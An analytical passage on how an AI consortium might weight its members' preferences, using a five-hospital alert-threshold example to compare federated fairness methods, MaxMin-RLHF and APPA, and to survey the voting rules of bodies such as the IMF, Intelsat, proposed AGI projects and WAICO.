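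### Training for the worst case

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, started from a statistical worry. Ordinary federated training assumes that future cases will come from the members in proportion to their data, which may be false. They proposed a model that does as well as possible under any mixture of members:

min over *w* of max over λ of Σ λₖLₖ(*w*).

Here *w* stands for the model's parameters, Lₖ for its average loss on member *k*'s data, and λₖ for that member's weight. The formula describes a game in which an opponent picks the weights after seeing the model. The opponent maximizes the weighted loss by putting all the weight on the member with the highest loss. Training then improves the model for that member until another member has the highest loss. For the five hospitals, the game ends at a value of 12, with half the weight on A, the other half shared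 between C and E, and none on B or D. The unknown mixture of members corresponds to the unknown position in Rawls's argument.

In one experiment, a model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The data covered 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. Worst-case training raised accuracy for the doctorate group from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. Among 100,000 people with the same mix, that means about 24 more correct predictions for people with doctorates and about 2,000 fewer for the rest, which is the kind of exchange Harsanyi objected to. On a clothing-image dataset, though, worst-case training raised accuracy for the worst category from 71.2% to 74.5% without lowering overall accuracy.

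Mohri and colleagues also let the designer limit the opponent's choice of weights and penalise weights far from the data shares, in order to reduce noise. If all the weight moved to C, the model would in effect learn from 5,000 judgements instead of 100,000. The hospitals could use the same method as a political safeguard, for example by allowing no member more than 30% of the weight.

### An adjustable version

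Li and colleagues found the worst-case rule too rigid and added a setting, *q*, that controls how strongly training favours badly served members. They adapted the idea from α-fairness, a family of rules for sharing capacity in communication networks. Their objective is to minimise

Σ pₖFₖ^(q+1)/(q + 1),

where Fₖ is member *k*'s loss and pₖ is a fixed starting weight. Differentiating shows what happens at each step of training: member *k*'s pull on the model is proportional to pₖFₖ^q. If *q* is 0, only the starting weights matter. If *q* is 1, a member with twice the loss gets twice the pull. As *q* grows, the rule approaches the worst-case one.

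If the hospitals use the gap in *x* as the loss, with data-volume starting weights and a *q* of 1, then at an *x* of 7, C's gap is 13 and A's is 3. This raises C's share of the pull from 5% to 17% and lowers A's from 60% to 47%. The upward and downward pulls then balance, so the result is 7.

| Starting weights | *q* = 0 (median) | *q* = 1 (mean) | *q* = 3 | Very large *q* (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
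| Data volume | 4 | 7 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Equal institutional | 10 | 12 | 12.4 | 12 |
| Population | 10 | 10 | 11.4 | 12 |

The median, the mean and the midpoint thus belong to one family. With adaptive weighting, the hospitals still have to argue over fixed weights unless *q* is very large, because even at *q* = 3 the choice of starting weights moves *x* from 9.6 to 12.4.

The experiments show that accuracy for the worst-served can rise with little or no loss in average accuracy. In a network of sensors that classify vehicles, a *q* of 5 raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of the sensors from 43.0% to 69.9%, while the average rose from 87.3% to 87.7%. On the census data, one setting raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.9% to 74.1% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points. Li and colleagues also compared their rule with equal weights for every device. Equal weights often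 gave fairer results on the training data but less fair results on new data, probably because the model overfitted to devices with few examples. Their rule, by contrast, reduces a device's weight once its loss is small.

All of these tests pooled evidence, and a better model of vehicle sounds can help one sensor without hurting another. But when the hospitals pool values, moving *x* from 7 to 12 brings it 5 closer to what C wants and 5 further from what A wants, and better training cannot avoid that.

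The right *q* is also hard to choose in advance. The values that Li and colleagues selected ranged from 0.001 to 5, depending on the dataset, and they suggest training several models and choosing among them. A consortium would then be choosing between finished models when everyone can see which members gain and lose under each. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the family omits proportional fairness, the rule based on percentage gains, which is the middle case of the original α-fairness.

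### Bringing the worst case into preference training

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the worst-case idea to language models. They proved that training on a single reward model must serve a distinctive group worse than training a model only for that group. The minimum shortfall grows with how unusual the group's preferences are and with 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the feedback. That factor is 0.4 for A, which has 60% of the judgements, and 0.9 for C and E together, which have 10%. In a demonstration with film reviews, most raters favoured positive text and a minority favoured short text. The standard method produced very positive text and ignored length.

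Their alternative sorts annotators into groups by the pattern of their choices and learns a reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards. Sorting by preference would probably put C and E into one group, regardless of who owned them.

The same year, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a family of rules between the average and the minimum. If member *i* gives an answer the reward rᵢ, the combined reward is

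(1/α) log[(1/N) Σ exp(αrᵢ)].

At α = 0 the rule is defined as the plain average. As α becomes very negative, the result approaches the minimum, and as α becomes very large, it approaches the maximum. In the earlier example, three members scored a divisive answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three scored a bland one 0.6. With α = −1, the divisive answer gets 0.66 and still wins. With α = −5, it gets 0.50 and loses. The winner changes at about α = −2.3, so someone has to decide whether to set α above or below that value.

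Park and colleagues chose this family because it meets six requirements from social choice theory. One is symmetry, which gives every member the same standing. Another is that members who are indifferent between two answers don't affect the choice between them. Their experiment with the rule was limited. It combined scores for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence rather than the views of different people, and they reported sample outputs instead of measurements.

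### APPA step by step

A fixed α treats every member alike throughout training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, replaced it with a separate weight for each group that depends on how the model has treated that group so far. One round of training works like this:

1. The server's model answers a batch of survey questions. Each group scores every answer from 0 to 1 and sends back the scores.
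2. The server looks up each group's running score, *h*, from earlier rounds and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1). This is a "reversed softmax", since lower scores earn higher weights. The weights sum to 1.
3. The server calculates a fairness index. For each question it divides the standard deviation of the groups' scores by their mean, squares the result, adds 1 and takes the reciprocal. It then averages over the questions. An index of 1 means that all groups gave identical scores.
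4. If the index is at least 0.99, the server takes the plain average of the groups' scores. Otherwise it combines them as log[(1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g)], where α_g is the group's weight and r_g its score. This is usually close to a weighted average.
5. The server adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers, then updates each running score to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's average for the batch.

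The running score keeps one odd batch from changing the weights much, but the 0.1 in the second step makes them very sensitive to lasting differences. A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight, and one whose score is 0.5 lower gets 148 times as much.

Suppose each hospital scores a shared *x* as 1 minus 0.05 for every false alarm between that *x* and the hospital's own. At an *x* of 7, A's score is 0.85 and C's is 0.35, so C gets 148 times A's weight. APPA never reduces a weight to zero, but A's would be about 0.3%. As *x* rises, A's score falls and its weight recovers, and the process settles at about 12.3, close to the midpoint. The hospitals disagree so much that the fairness index stays below 0.99 for any *x* between 4 and 20, so APPA never switches to the plain average.

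### How well it worked

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on two collections of multiple-choice opinion surveys. The members were countries in the first collection and American demographic groups, such as Protestants, Republicans or people earning over $100,000, in the second. They trained three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two tasks: predicting what share of a group would choose each option, and ranking the options by popularity. The table gives the score of the worst-served group, where 1 is perfect.

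| Task | Model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Ranking, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
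| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Shares, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |

The headline result, an improvement of up to 28% over averaging, comes from the first row. APPA's gain over the original Gemma model is much smaller. The original model's worst-served country scored 0.434, and a first stage of training, on the most common answer to each question, lowered that score to 0.329. Further training with averaging raised it only to 0.359, while APPA reached 0.461, 6% above the original score. When Gemma and Llama predicted shares, APPA's advantage over averaging was only 2% to 4%. In the American ranking task, the minimum rule served the worst-off group slightly better than APPA did with two of the three models.

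The minimum rule also did best when Qwen3-0.6B predicted shares for the American groups, with an average score of 0.823 against 0.780 for APPA. Its scores were also more even across groups. Srewa and colleagues think the model was too small to respond to the adaptive weights.

Surprisingly, APPA usually raised the minimum score more than the minimum rule did, perhaps partly because the two minimums differ. The minimum rule uses the lowest score on each question, which may come from Nigeria on one question and Germany on the next, while the table reports the lowest country average over all questions. APPA also beat plain averaging on the average score in most of the tests, which is harder to explain because plain averaging is designed to raise that score. Some of the differences may be random variation in training, and the published figures have no error ranges.

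Srewa and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method in 2025 on one model and the country survey. Its threshold for switching to the plain average was a fairness index of 0.9. On two of the measures for predicting shares, the index was already 0.97 or higher before reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive step probably made little difference. They acknowledged that the survey may make agreement between groups relatively easy and called for tests on more conflicting preferences. The newer version raised the threshold and added the American groups, but neither survey contains a conflict as sharp as the one between A and C.

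No human scored the answers in either version. Many countries had answered only some of the questions, so a separate model trained on the survey data predicted each group's views. Those predictions were both the reward in training and the standard in the test, so any group that the predictor misunderstood would look well served. The tasks were also all multiple choice, but a hospital chatbot writes whole paragraphs, and a group may accept what an answer says and still object to its tone.

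### The reward for complaining

An institution can gain even more by exaggerating under the worst-case rule than under the mean. If C reports an *x* of 40 instead of 20, the midpoint rises from 12 to (4 + 40)/2 = 22, which is higher than C really wants. C can get exactly 20 by reporting 36, whereas under the equally weighted mean it would need to report 60. A can't cancel this out, since even if it reports 0, C's report of 40 keeps the result at 20. APPA is nearly as easy to manipulate. With the scoring described above, C's report of 40 would move APPA's result from about 12.3 to 21.7.

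Park and colleagues give an example in which one person can get exactly the result they want by lying, however many others disagree. Everyone divides 100% between two answers. All but one split it 20–80, and the last person's honest split is 60–40. The minimum rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20 and 40, and rescales them to 33–67. If the last person instead claims to favour the first answer by about 87 to 13, the lowest figures are 20 and 13, which rescale to 60–40.

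Under APPA, a member can gain weight without misstating which answers it prefers. Suppose five members all score the model's answers at about 0.8, and one starts subtracting 0.4 from every score it sends, which leaves its ranking of the answers unchanged. Its weight rises from 20% to 36% after one round and approaches 93% as its running score falls toward 0.4. The server has no access to the member's data, so it can't check whether the low scores are genuine.

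The risk is smaller when the members pool evidence. If "badly served" means that the model's forecasts are often wrong at C, an auditor can compare those forecasts with what happened to C's patients. No such record exists for *x*, so the auditor has only C's own report of how dissatisfied it is.

Park and colleagues propose charging each member the amount by which its report makes the result worse for everyone else. Suppose each hospital's dissatisfaction is the square of its gap, and the shared *x* is the equally weighted mean, which minimises total dissatisfaction. Without C, the other four would choose 10. C's honest report moves the result to 12 and adds 4 × 2² = 16 to their dissatisfaction, so C pays 16. Its own dissatisfaction is 8² = 64, so its charge and dissatisfaction sum to 80. If C reports 40 instead, the result is 16. C's dissatisfaction falls to 16, but its charge rises to 4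 × 6² = 144, and the sum doubles to 160.

They proved that honesty is a member's best strategy under such a charge, whatever the others report, and that such charges can support rules across their α family. They didn't test the charges in an experiment. They suggest that a government could impose them as a tax, or a technology company could build them into what it pays annotators. Hospitals would first have to put a price on dissatisfaction. If paying bothers a wealthy hospital less than a poor one, the wealthy hospital can afford to claim larger gaps, and the charge would let it buy influence.

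### Abhorrent views

APPA can give a harmful demand too much weight even when hospitals report their scores honestly. Suppose a sixth hospital joins and wants the model to delay alerts for patients who can't pay. The model doesn't do this, so the hospital scores its answers at 0.1 while the other five score them at 0.9. Equal weighting would give the sixth hospital a sixth of the weight. APPA gives a hospital more weight the lower it scores the model, so the sixth hospital would get 99.8%, and training would move the model toward its view until its score improved.

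Rawls addressed this problem, but the training formulas leave out his answer. He measured disadvantage by people's rights, opportunities and income, not by how satisfied they were, and he gave no weight to wants that only injustice could satisfy. On that view, the newcomer's frustration doesn't make it badly off. The hospitals could follow him by basing the weights on what happens to patients, such as how often the model misses a deteriorating patient at each site. This would work for accuracy but wouldn't settle *x*, because a very low threshold would reduce missed cases everywhere, and the hospitals disagree about how many false alarms that is worth.

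The consortium could also rule out some demands before it pools anything. Harsanyi, who otherwise wanted everyone's preferences to count, excluded those that come from malice or envy. The formula has to change too, because with only a ban on the model's behaviour, the newcomer would go on reporting low scores and gaining weight on every other question. The formula could instead measure how far each member falls short of the best result that the rules allow it. If the newcomer scores 0.1 and could score at most 0.15 under any permitted model, its shortfall is 0.05. At an *x* of 7, C scores 0.35 and could score 1, so its shortfall is 0.65, and C gets the extra weight.

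This correction also helps when a hospital is hard to serve for innocent reasons. If E's records are so incomplete that no model could get below 30% errors there, an error rate of 32% is a small shortfall. A rule based only on the error rate would keep favouring E over hospitals where training could do more good. Chakraborty and colleagues use a similar measure in their proof: the difference between what a group gets from the shared model and what it would get from its own.

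Defenders of adaptive weighting can fairly reply that fixed weights don't screen out abhorrent views either. If A and B wanted to delay alerts for patients who can't pay, population weights would give them 75% of the vote, while adaptive weights would at least protect the hospitals that objected. Every scheme needs limits on what members can demand, but adaptive weighting needs them more urgently than fixed weighting does, because it increases a member's weight when the model rejects that member's demand.

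Limits can't settle the cases in between. A hospital with only one night nurse and a hospital with an unreasonable dislike of software could send the server the same low scores. The other institutions would have to ask both for their reasons before letting the scores raise either hospital's weight.

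## How existing consortia and proposals distribute votes

The founders of real organisations usually combine several bases for weighting votes. They also require larger majorities for some decisions than for others, so a member with few votes may still be able to block a decision it cares about.

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI, roughly estimates that about 45% of intergovernmental organisations in the period after the Second World War decided by majority with one vote per member, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted the votes. Weighted voting is most common in development banks and in organisations that manage trade in a commodity, where members can measure capital or exports. The overview took about 20 hours to produce and draws much of its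 information from conversations with language models, so it is a better guide to the range of rules than to their details.

### Countries and people: the EU Council

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws. A proposal usually passes if at least 55% of the countries (15) support it and those countries have at least 65% of the EU's population. The required share of countries rises to 72% when the proposal doesn't come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. Tax and security matters generally need unanimity.

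The EU's voting rule protects small members by counting countries and large ones by counting people. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so they could block any proposal on population alone. The treaty prevents this by requiring a blocking group to include at least four countries.

If the five hospitals copied the double majority, a proposal would need the support of three hospitals that together serve at least 650,000 people. Nine groups of hospitals could pass a proposal, and all nine include B, because the other four hospitals serve only 550,000 people. B would therefore have a veto, which the hospitals could remove by adopting their own version of the four-country rule, so that no hospital could block a proposal alone. The table shows each hospital's power, again measured by its share of the swings.

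| Hospital | Share of people | Power: simple majority of population weights | Power: double majority | Power: double majority, no single veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 13% | 24% | 25% |
| B | 45% | 57% | 43% | 33% |
| C | 10% | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| D | 5% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| E | 10% | 13% | 14% | 17% |

A gains the most from the double majority, because B can no longer ignore A and win with one small partner, as B can under a simple majority of population weights.

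Requiring a large majority also makes the existing value harder to change. Suppose the hospitals start from some *x* and vote on proposals to raise or lower it. Under the double majority they end up at 10 wherever they start. B, C and E can raise any lower value, since they serve exactly 65% of the people, and A, B and D can reduce any higher one. But if the population requirement were two-thirds, B, C and E would fall just short, and any starting value between 6 and 10 would stay where it was. Whoever chose the starting value would then have more influence than the voting weights give them. A shared model always has a starting value, because it behaves in some way before anyone votes.

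### Quotas and vetoes: the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member has the same number of basic votes, which make up about 5% of the total, plus votes in proportion to its quota, the amount of money it commits. A formula guides the quotas:

(0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95.

Each of the four terms is a country's share of the world total. GDP is a weighted average of GDP at market exchange rates (60%) and GDP adjusted for local prices (40%). Openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent slightly reduces the gap between large and small members. Quotas differ from the formula's results because governments negotiate them.

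Basic votes and the exponent do little for small countries, though both look like concessions to them. If the hospitals started from population weights, applied the same exponent and shared 5.5% of the votes equally, D's weight would rise from 5% to 6.2% and the mean *x* from 10 to 10.2. Sharing half the votes equally would give D 12.5% and raise the mean to 11.

The thresholds for special decisions matter more. Forethought's overview lists 70% for investment decisions and 85% for amendments and quota changes. Blocking an 85% decision takes more than 15% of the votes, so a country with 14% could not do it alone. The United States, with about 16.5%, is the only country that can.

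Since changes to quotas also need 85%, the United States can veto any reduction in its own share. Developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every quota, which raises more money but leaves countries' relative shares unchanged, and they postponed the argument over those shares. Similarly, if the hospitals weight by population and C's region grows, the hospitals that would lose weight could refuse to update the figures, unless the founding agreement makes the update automatic.

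Small IMF members elect a shared executive director, who casts the votes of the whole group. At the World Bank, a director can't split a group's votes, so a country that disagrees with the rest of its group has its votes counted for the side it opposes. Similarly, when a hospital casts one undivided vote, patients in the minority add weight to the side they oppose.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, a branch of the World Bank that insures foreign investments, goes much further than basic votes by adding parity votes, which give developed and developing countries equal totals as groups. If the five hospitals gave half the votes to A, B and D and half to the rural hospitals, C and E, and weighted by population within each half, *x* would be 13.75. C and E would do better than under any fixed weighting considered so far, but only if the agreement named rural hospitals as one of the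 groups. If the groups were instead teaching hospitals and all others, C and E might gain nothing.

### Intelsat, where votes followed use

Intelsat built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members contributed capital and paid to use the network, and their votes depended on how much they used it.

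Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat allocated votes by use. The founders estimated use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States just over 60% of the votes. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which inflated the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. As new members joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but the agreement capped the newcomers' total at 17%, so the American share couldn't fall below 50.5%.

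The United States could block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required at least some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the United States could then pass these decisions without European support. Most decisions were unanimous, though members may agree more readily when they know how a vote would go.

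If the hospitals weighted votes by use, the natural measure would be patients monitored. If they also copied the Intelsat rule, with A in the American role, A could pass a major decision with the support of either B, which has 27.3% of the patients, or D, which has 15.2%. C and E together have 12.1%, so their support alone wouldn't be enough until the requirement dropped to 8.5%.

One reason to weight votes by use is that heavy users have more to lose from a bad system. But use also depends on how well the system suits each member. Suppose C and E find that the shared threshold misses too many of their patients, and stop using the model for half of them. Their weights fall from 6.1% to 3.2% each, and the mean *x* falls from 7.9 to 7.1, further from the 20 they want. Adaptive weighting would have raised their weights in response to the same problem. A hospital could also gain votes by running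 the model on healthy patients who don't need it.

The founders treated the 1964 terms as temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% regardless of how much the United States used the system. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a separate meeting where votes still depended on use. The Americans had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. In a consortium building an AI model, early choices may be harder to reverse, since members build their own systems and habits around the first version.

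### What money should buy

A member that invests more often expects more votes. The case for this resembles the argument that power should follow stakes:

1. A bad decision can cost investors their money.
2. A member that has invested more stands to lose more.
3. Those who stand to lose more should have more power over the decision.
4. Votes should therefore follow investment.

The third step needs to cover all losses, not only financial ones. A patient who has invested nothing may die if the model misses her deterioration. The second step is also doubtful when members differ in wealth, since losing a million dollars might close a ward at C but barely affect A.

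Voting by investment works better in an ordinary company because most shareholders share a goal, a good return. They disagree about how to get it, and a large shareholder has a strong reason to think carefully. The five hospitals disagree about the goal itself. Suppose A invests $5 million, B $3 million, D $1.5 million, and C and E $250,000 each. The mean *x* is then 6.9 and the threshold 12.7%, close to the result of data-volume weighting. C and E would have to raise their combined investment from $500,000 to almost $2.4 million to hold even a fifth of the votes. That money would buy influence over how the model treats A's patients as well as their own.

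As with data, a consortium can reward investors without giving them control of its values, for instance by letting their money count only in votes on budgets. The main difficulty is that a large investor may refuse to pay on those terms.

### Forethought's plan for an international AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies Intelsat's model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

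Votes would follow equity:

| Who holds the equity | Share | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half in equal shares per country and half by population | The plan promises influence only to members |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country is in good standing, whether or not it joins, if it neither trains frontier models without permission nor attacks members. The reserved equity combines equal weighting of institutions with weighting by population, but it is only a tenth of the project's equity. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the total equity. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment.

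Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include releasing or deploying a model and setting its alignment targets, the basic values developers train it to follow. One suggested constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

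The condition on founders gives the smaller ones much more influence than their votes do. If the eight split their 15% equally, each would have less than 2%. Four of them could still block a change to the model's values, because that would leave only five founders in favour. The United States could also block a change alone, since everyone else together has only 48%.

However, the draft treaty in the appendix requires two-thirds of the votes and omits the condition on founders. The United States would then need about 14.7% more, which it could get from later buyers without any founder's agreement.

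It might not need even that, because companies that buy equity get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. The summary of the plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, so its author presumably didn't intend this. A treaty would have to state whether the two-thirds refers to all equity or only to voting equity. The hospitals would face the same question if one of them abstained.

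The list of major decisions also leaves out some of the most important steps in preference training. It covers which company builds the model and the constraints on its written principles, but not who compares the model's answers or how the developers combine those judgements. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could settle them alone, even though they might affect the model's behaviour as much as the principles do.

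Founders would have some power besides their votes. Each would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. These measures protect against a takeover but are too drastic for settling a disagreement about how cautious a chatbot should be.

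The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people but would hold 67% of the equity. The author concedes that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries some control over a technology that the United States might otherwise dominate alone. This argument is about what the United States would accept. It doesn't justify 52% as a fair share, nor does the author claim it does. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

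Forethought's companion note *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project might grow into a world government. It recommends giving each country in the coalition fixed voting power, rather than one vote per country or one per person. Fixed shares would stop a rich member from buying more votes later, but they would also preserve the balance of power from the year the members signed, as IMF quotas tend to do.

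### Bostrom's shareholder model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes relying on ordinary share ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world would buy shares in them. He describes the idea as "basically the status quo", with stronger protection for investors and better corporate governance.

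One proposal would tie votes to the class of share. In its illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has 1,000, but all three receive the same profit. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company could restrict the other classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allocate Class C shares to key parties as founder shares. A single foreign country might be limited to 20%.

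Votes can be far out of proportion to investment. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every 1,000 shares, 900 are Class A, 99 are Class B and one is Class C. The three classes then have 900, 990 and 1,000 votes. The holder of the Class C share has 35% of the votes with 0.1% of the investment, while the public has 31% of the votes with 90% of the investment. A consortium could use the same share structure for the opposite purpose, by giving high-vote shares to members that serve many people and have little money.

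Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under the likely alternatives. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because the United States has only 4.2% of the world's people.

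The comparison assumes that people would own AGI companies in the same pattern as other stocks, and it leaves out high-vote shares, which could make control far more concentrated than ownership. Its baseline is also one country owning everything. One vote per person would score 0, though Bostrom doubts that current power-holders would agree to anything so inclusive. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let those people decide how to vote. That would be a form of two-tier aggregation in which money still determines the second set of weights.

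Shareholders would also have less direct control over the model's values than the countries in Forethought's plan. The company would choose its products, and the host government could forbid any it considered unsafe. An American company, for example, would operate under American law no matter how many of its shareholders were foreign. Other governments could regulate the product in their own countries, so a country with a large market would have some influence even if nobody there owned shares.

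### Equal votes: the World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's government has taken the opposite approach to votes. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It had 38 founding members by November 9, when China announced that it was the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's Xinhua report (*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

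Members decide by consensus in a council. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending. Magliveras (2026) quotes these terms from the agreement. Members get no extra votes for size or money.

With 38 members, a valid meeting needs at least 26, and 18 of those can carry a vote. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members with nearly half the world's population. The 18 smallest on that list have roughly 165 million people together, about an eighth as many as China, so equal votes give small countries the same large advantage here as in the UN General Assembly.

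The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that very few members could then make decisions. With three members, two make a quorum. He writes that one vote in favour would be enough, but decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so this could happen only if the other member abstained. His figure of 13 votes for the original 29 signatories also looks slightly low, because a quorum would be 20 members and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. His main point stands, since the first few countries to ratify could make rules before the rest join.

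Members will have equal votes but pay different amounts. The council will set each country's contribution using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may take account of the country's wealth. The organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims. This separates votes from payment, as the five hospitals could, but the organisation still depends financially on its largest funders.

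China proposed the organisation, hosts it and leads most other members in AI, so it may have much more influence than its one vote in 38 suggests. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape the standards together or adopt Chinese ones. The voting rule can't determine which happens, because a country without the engineers to draft a standard can only vote on drafts written by others.

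The organisation's tasks include sharing technology, training people and aligning technical standards, but not building one shared model with one set of values. If members later built such a model together, equal votes designed for general cooperation would decide questions that matter far more to some countries than to others.

### How the US organ network weighed competing goals

In all of these bodies, governments or investors vote on behalf of the people affected. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, has asked patients more directly. Its problem resembles choosing *x* because a lung given to one patient can't go to another, and no later event can prove which goal should have counted most.

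From 2005 the network ranked lung patients by a score based on

P − 2W,

where P is the number of days a patient could expect to live in the first year after a transplant and W is the number in the coming year without one. The 2 expresses a value judgement. Expecting to live ten days less without a transplant raised a patient's score as much as expecting to live 20 days longer with one.

When the network redesigned the score, it invited patients, donor families, professionals and the public to compare goals two at a time. For example, they might judge whether saving the most urgent patients matters more than long survival after the transplant, and by how much. This technique, the *analytic hierarchy process*, turns each person's comparisons into weights that sum to 1. A committee used the results as advice, tested possible weights in computer simulations and collected public comments before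 choosing the final weights.

The score that took effect in 2023 gave 25% of the weight to urgency, 25% to survival after the transplant and 25% to access for particular patients, mainly children. Another 15% went to patients whose blood type, height or immune system makes a match hard to find, and 10% to avoiding long or costly transport. These weights apply to goals, not members, but someone still had to decide how much each participant's answers counted.

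An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose 80 professionals consider survival after a transplant twice as important as urgency, while 20 patients consider urgency four times as important as survival. One standard way to combine such ratios is the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If every person counts equally, the combined ratio is

2^0.8 × (1/4)^0.2 ≈ 1.32,

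so survival gets 57% of the weight and urgency 43%. If the two groups count equally, the ratio is √(2 × 1/4) ≈ 0.71, and urgency gets 59%. An exercise open to anyone gives most weight to whichever group turns out in the largest numbers, which is data-volume weighting again. Publishing the results for each group separately would let a committee see the difference before it chose.

A goal's weight also differs from its influence on the ranking, much as a member's does. For example, the number of points given for being a child doesn't affect how two adults rank against each other. If the hospitals asked patients to weigh missed cases against false alarms in this way, they should test the answers on real records to see which patients would get a different decision.

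The network kept the final decision with its committee and board. This guards against a badly worded question or an unrepresentative group of volunteers, but it also lets professionals overrule patients. The hospitals could do the same but require the committee to explain in writing whenever it departs from the patients' answers.

### Sharing a base without sharing every value

Ten competing drug companies avoided most of these problems in MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with European Union support. They wanted better predictions of how molecules behave in laboratory tests, but none would reveal its own compounds. They used federated learning but shared only the main body of the model, which learned general features of molecules. Each company kept its final layers private, and these predicted the results of its own tests. The server combined the updates in encrypted form so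 that nobody could read a single company's contribution.

The partners had to agree on how to prepare their data, how to combine the updates and what to keep secret, but each company used its own part of the model to choose which diseases to pursue and how toxic a promising compound could be. The shared part pooled evidence, and a company with more data could affect it more without imposing its business priorities on the others.

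Project Tapestry would apply a similar design to large language models. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a planning meeting of about 30 researchers and partners in Paris in May 2026. A consortium would train a shared base model, and countries, companies or other members would continue training it on their own data. They could submit the resulting changes, but not the data, to be reviewed and merged into the next base model. Each member could also keep a version adapted to its own laws, language and values.

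The workshop report does not specify how to weight the returned updates or distribute votes. The members are still designing the project's governance. They have discussed keeping a record of every contribution, being able to remove contributions later, and granting review rights like those of the maintainers who approve changes to open-source software.

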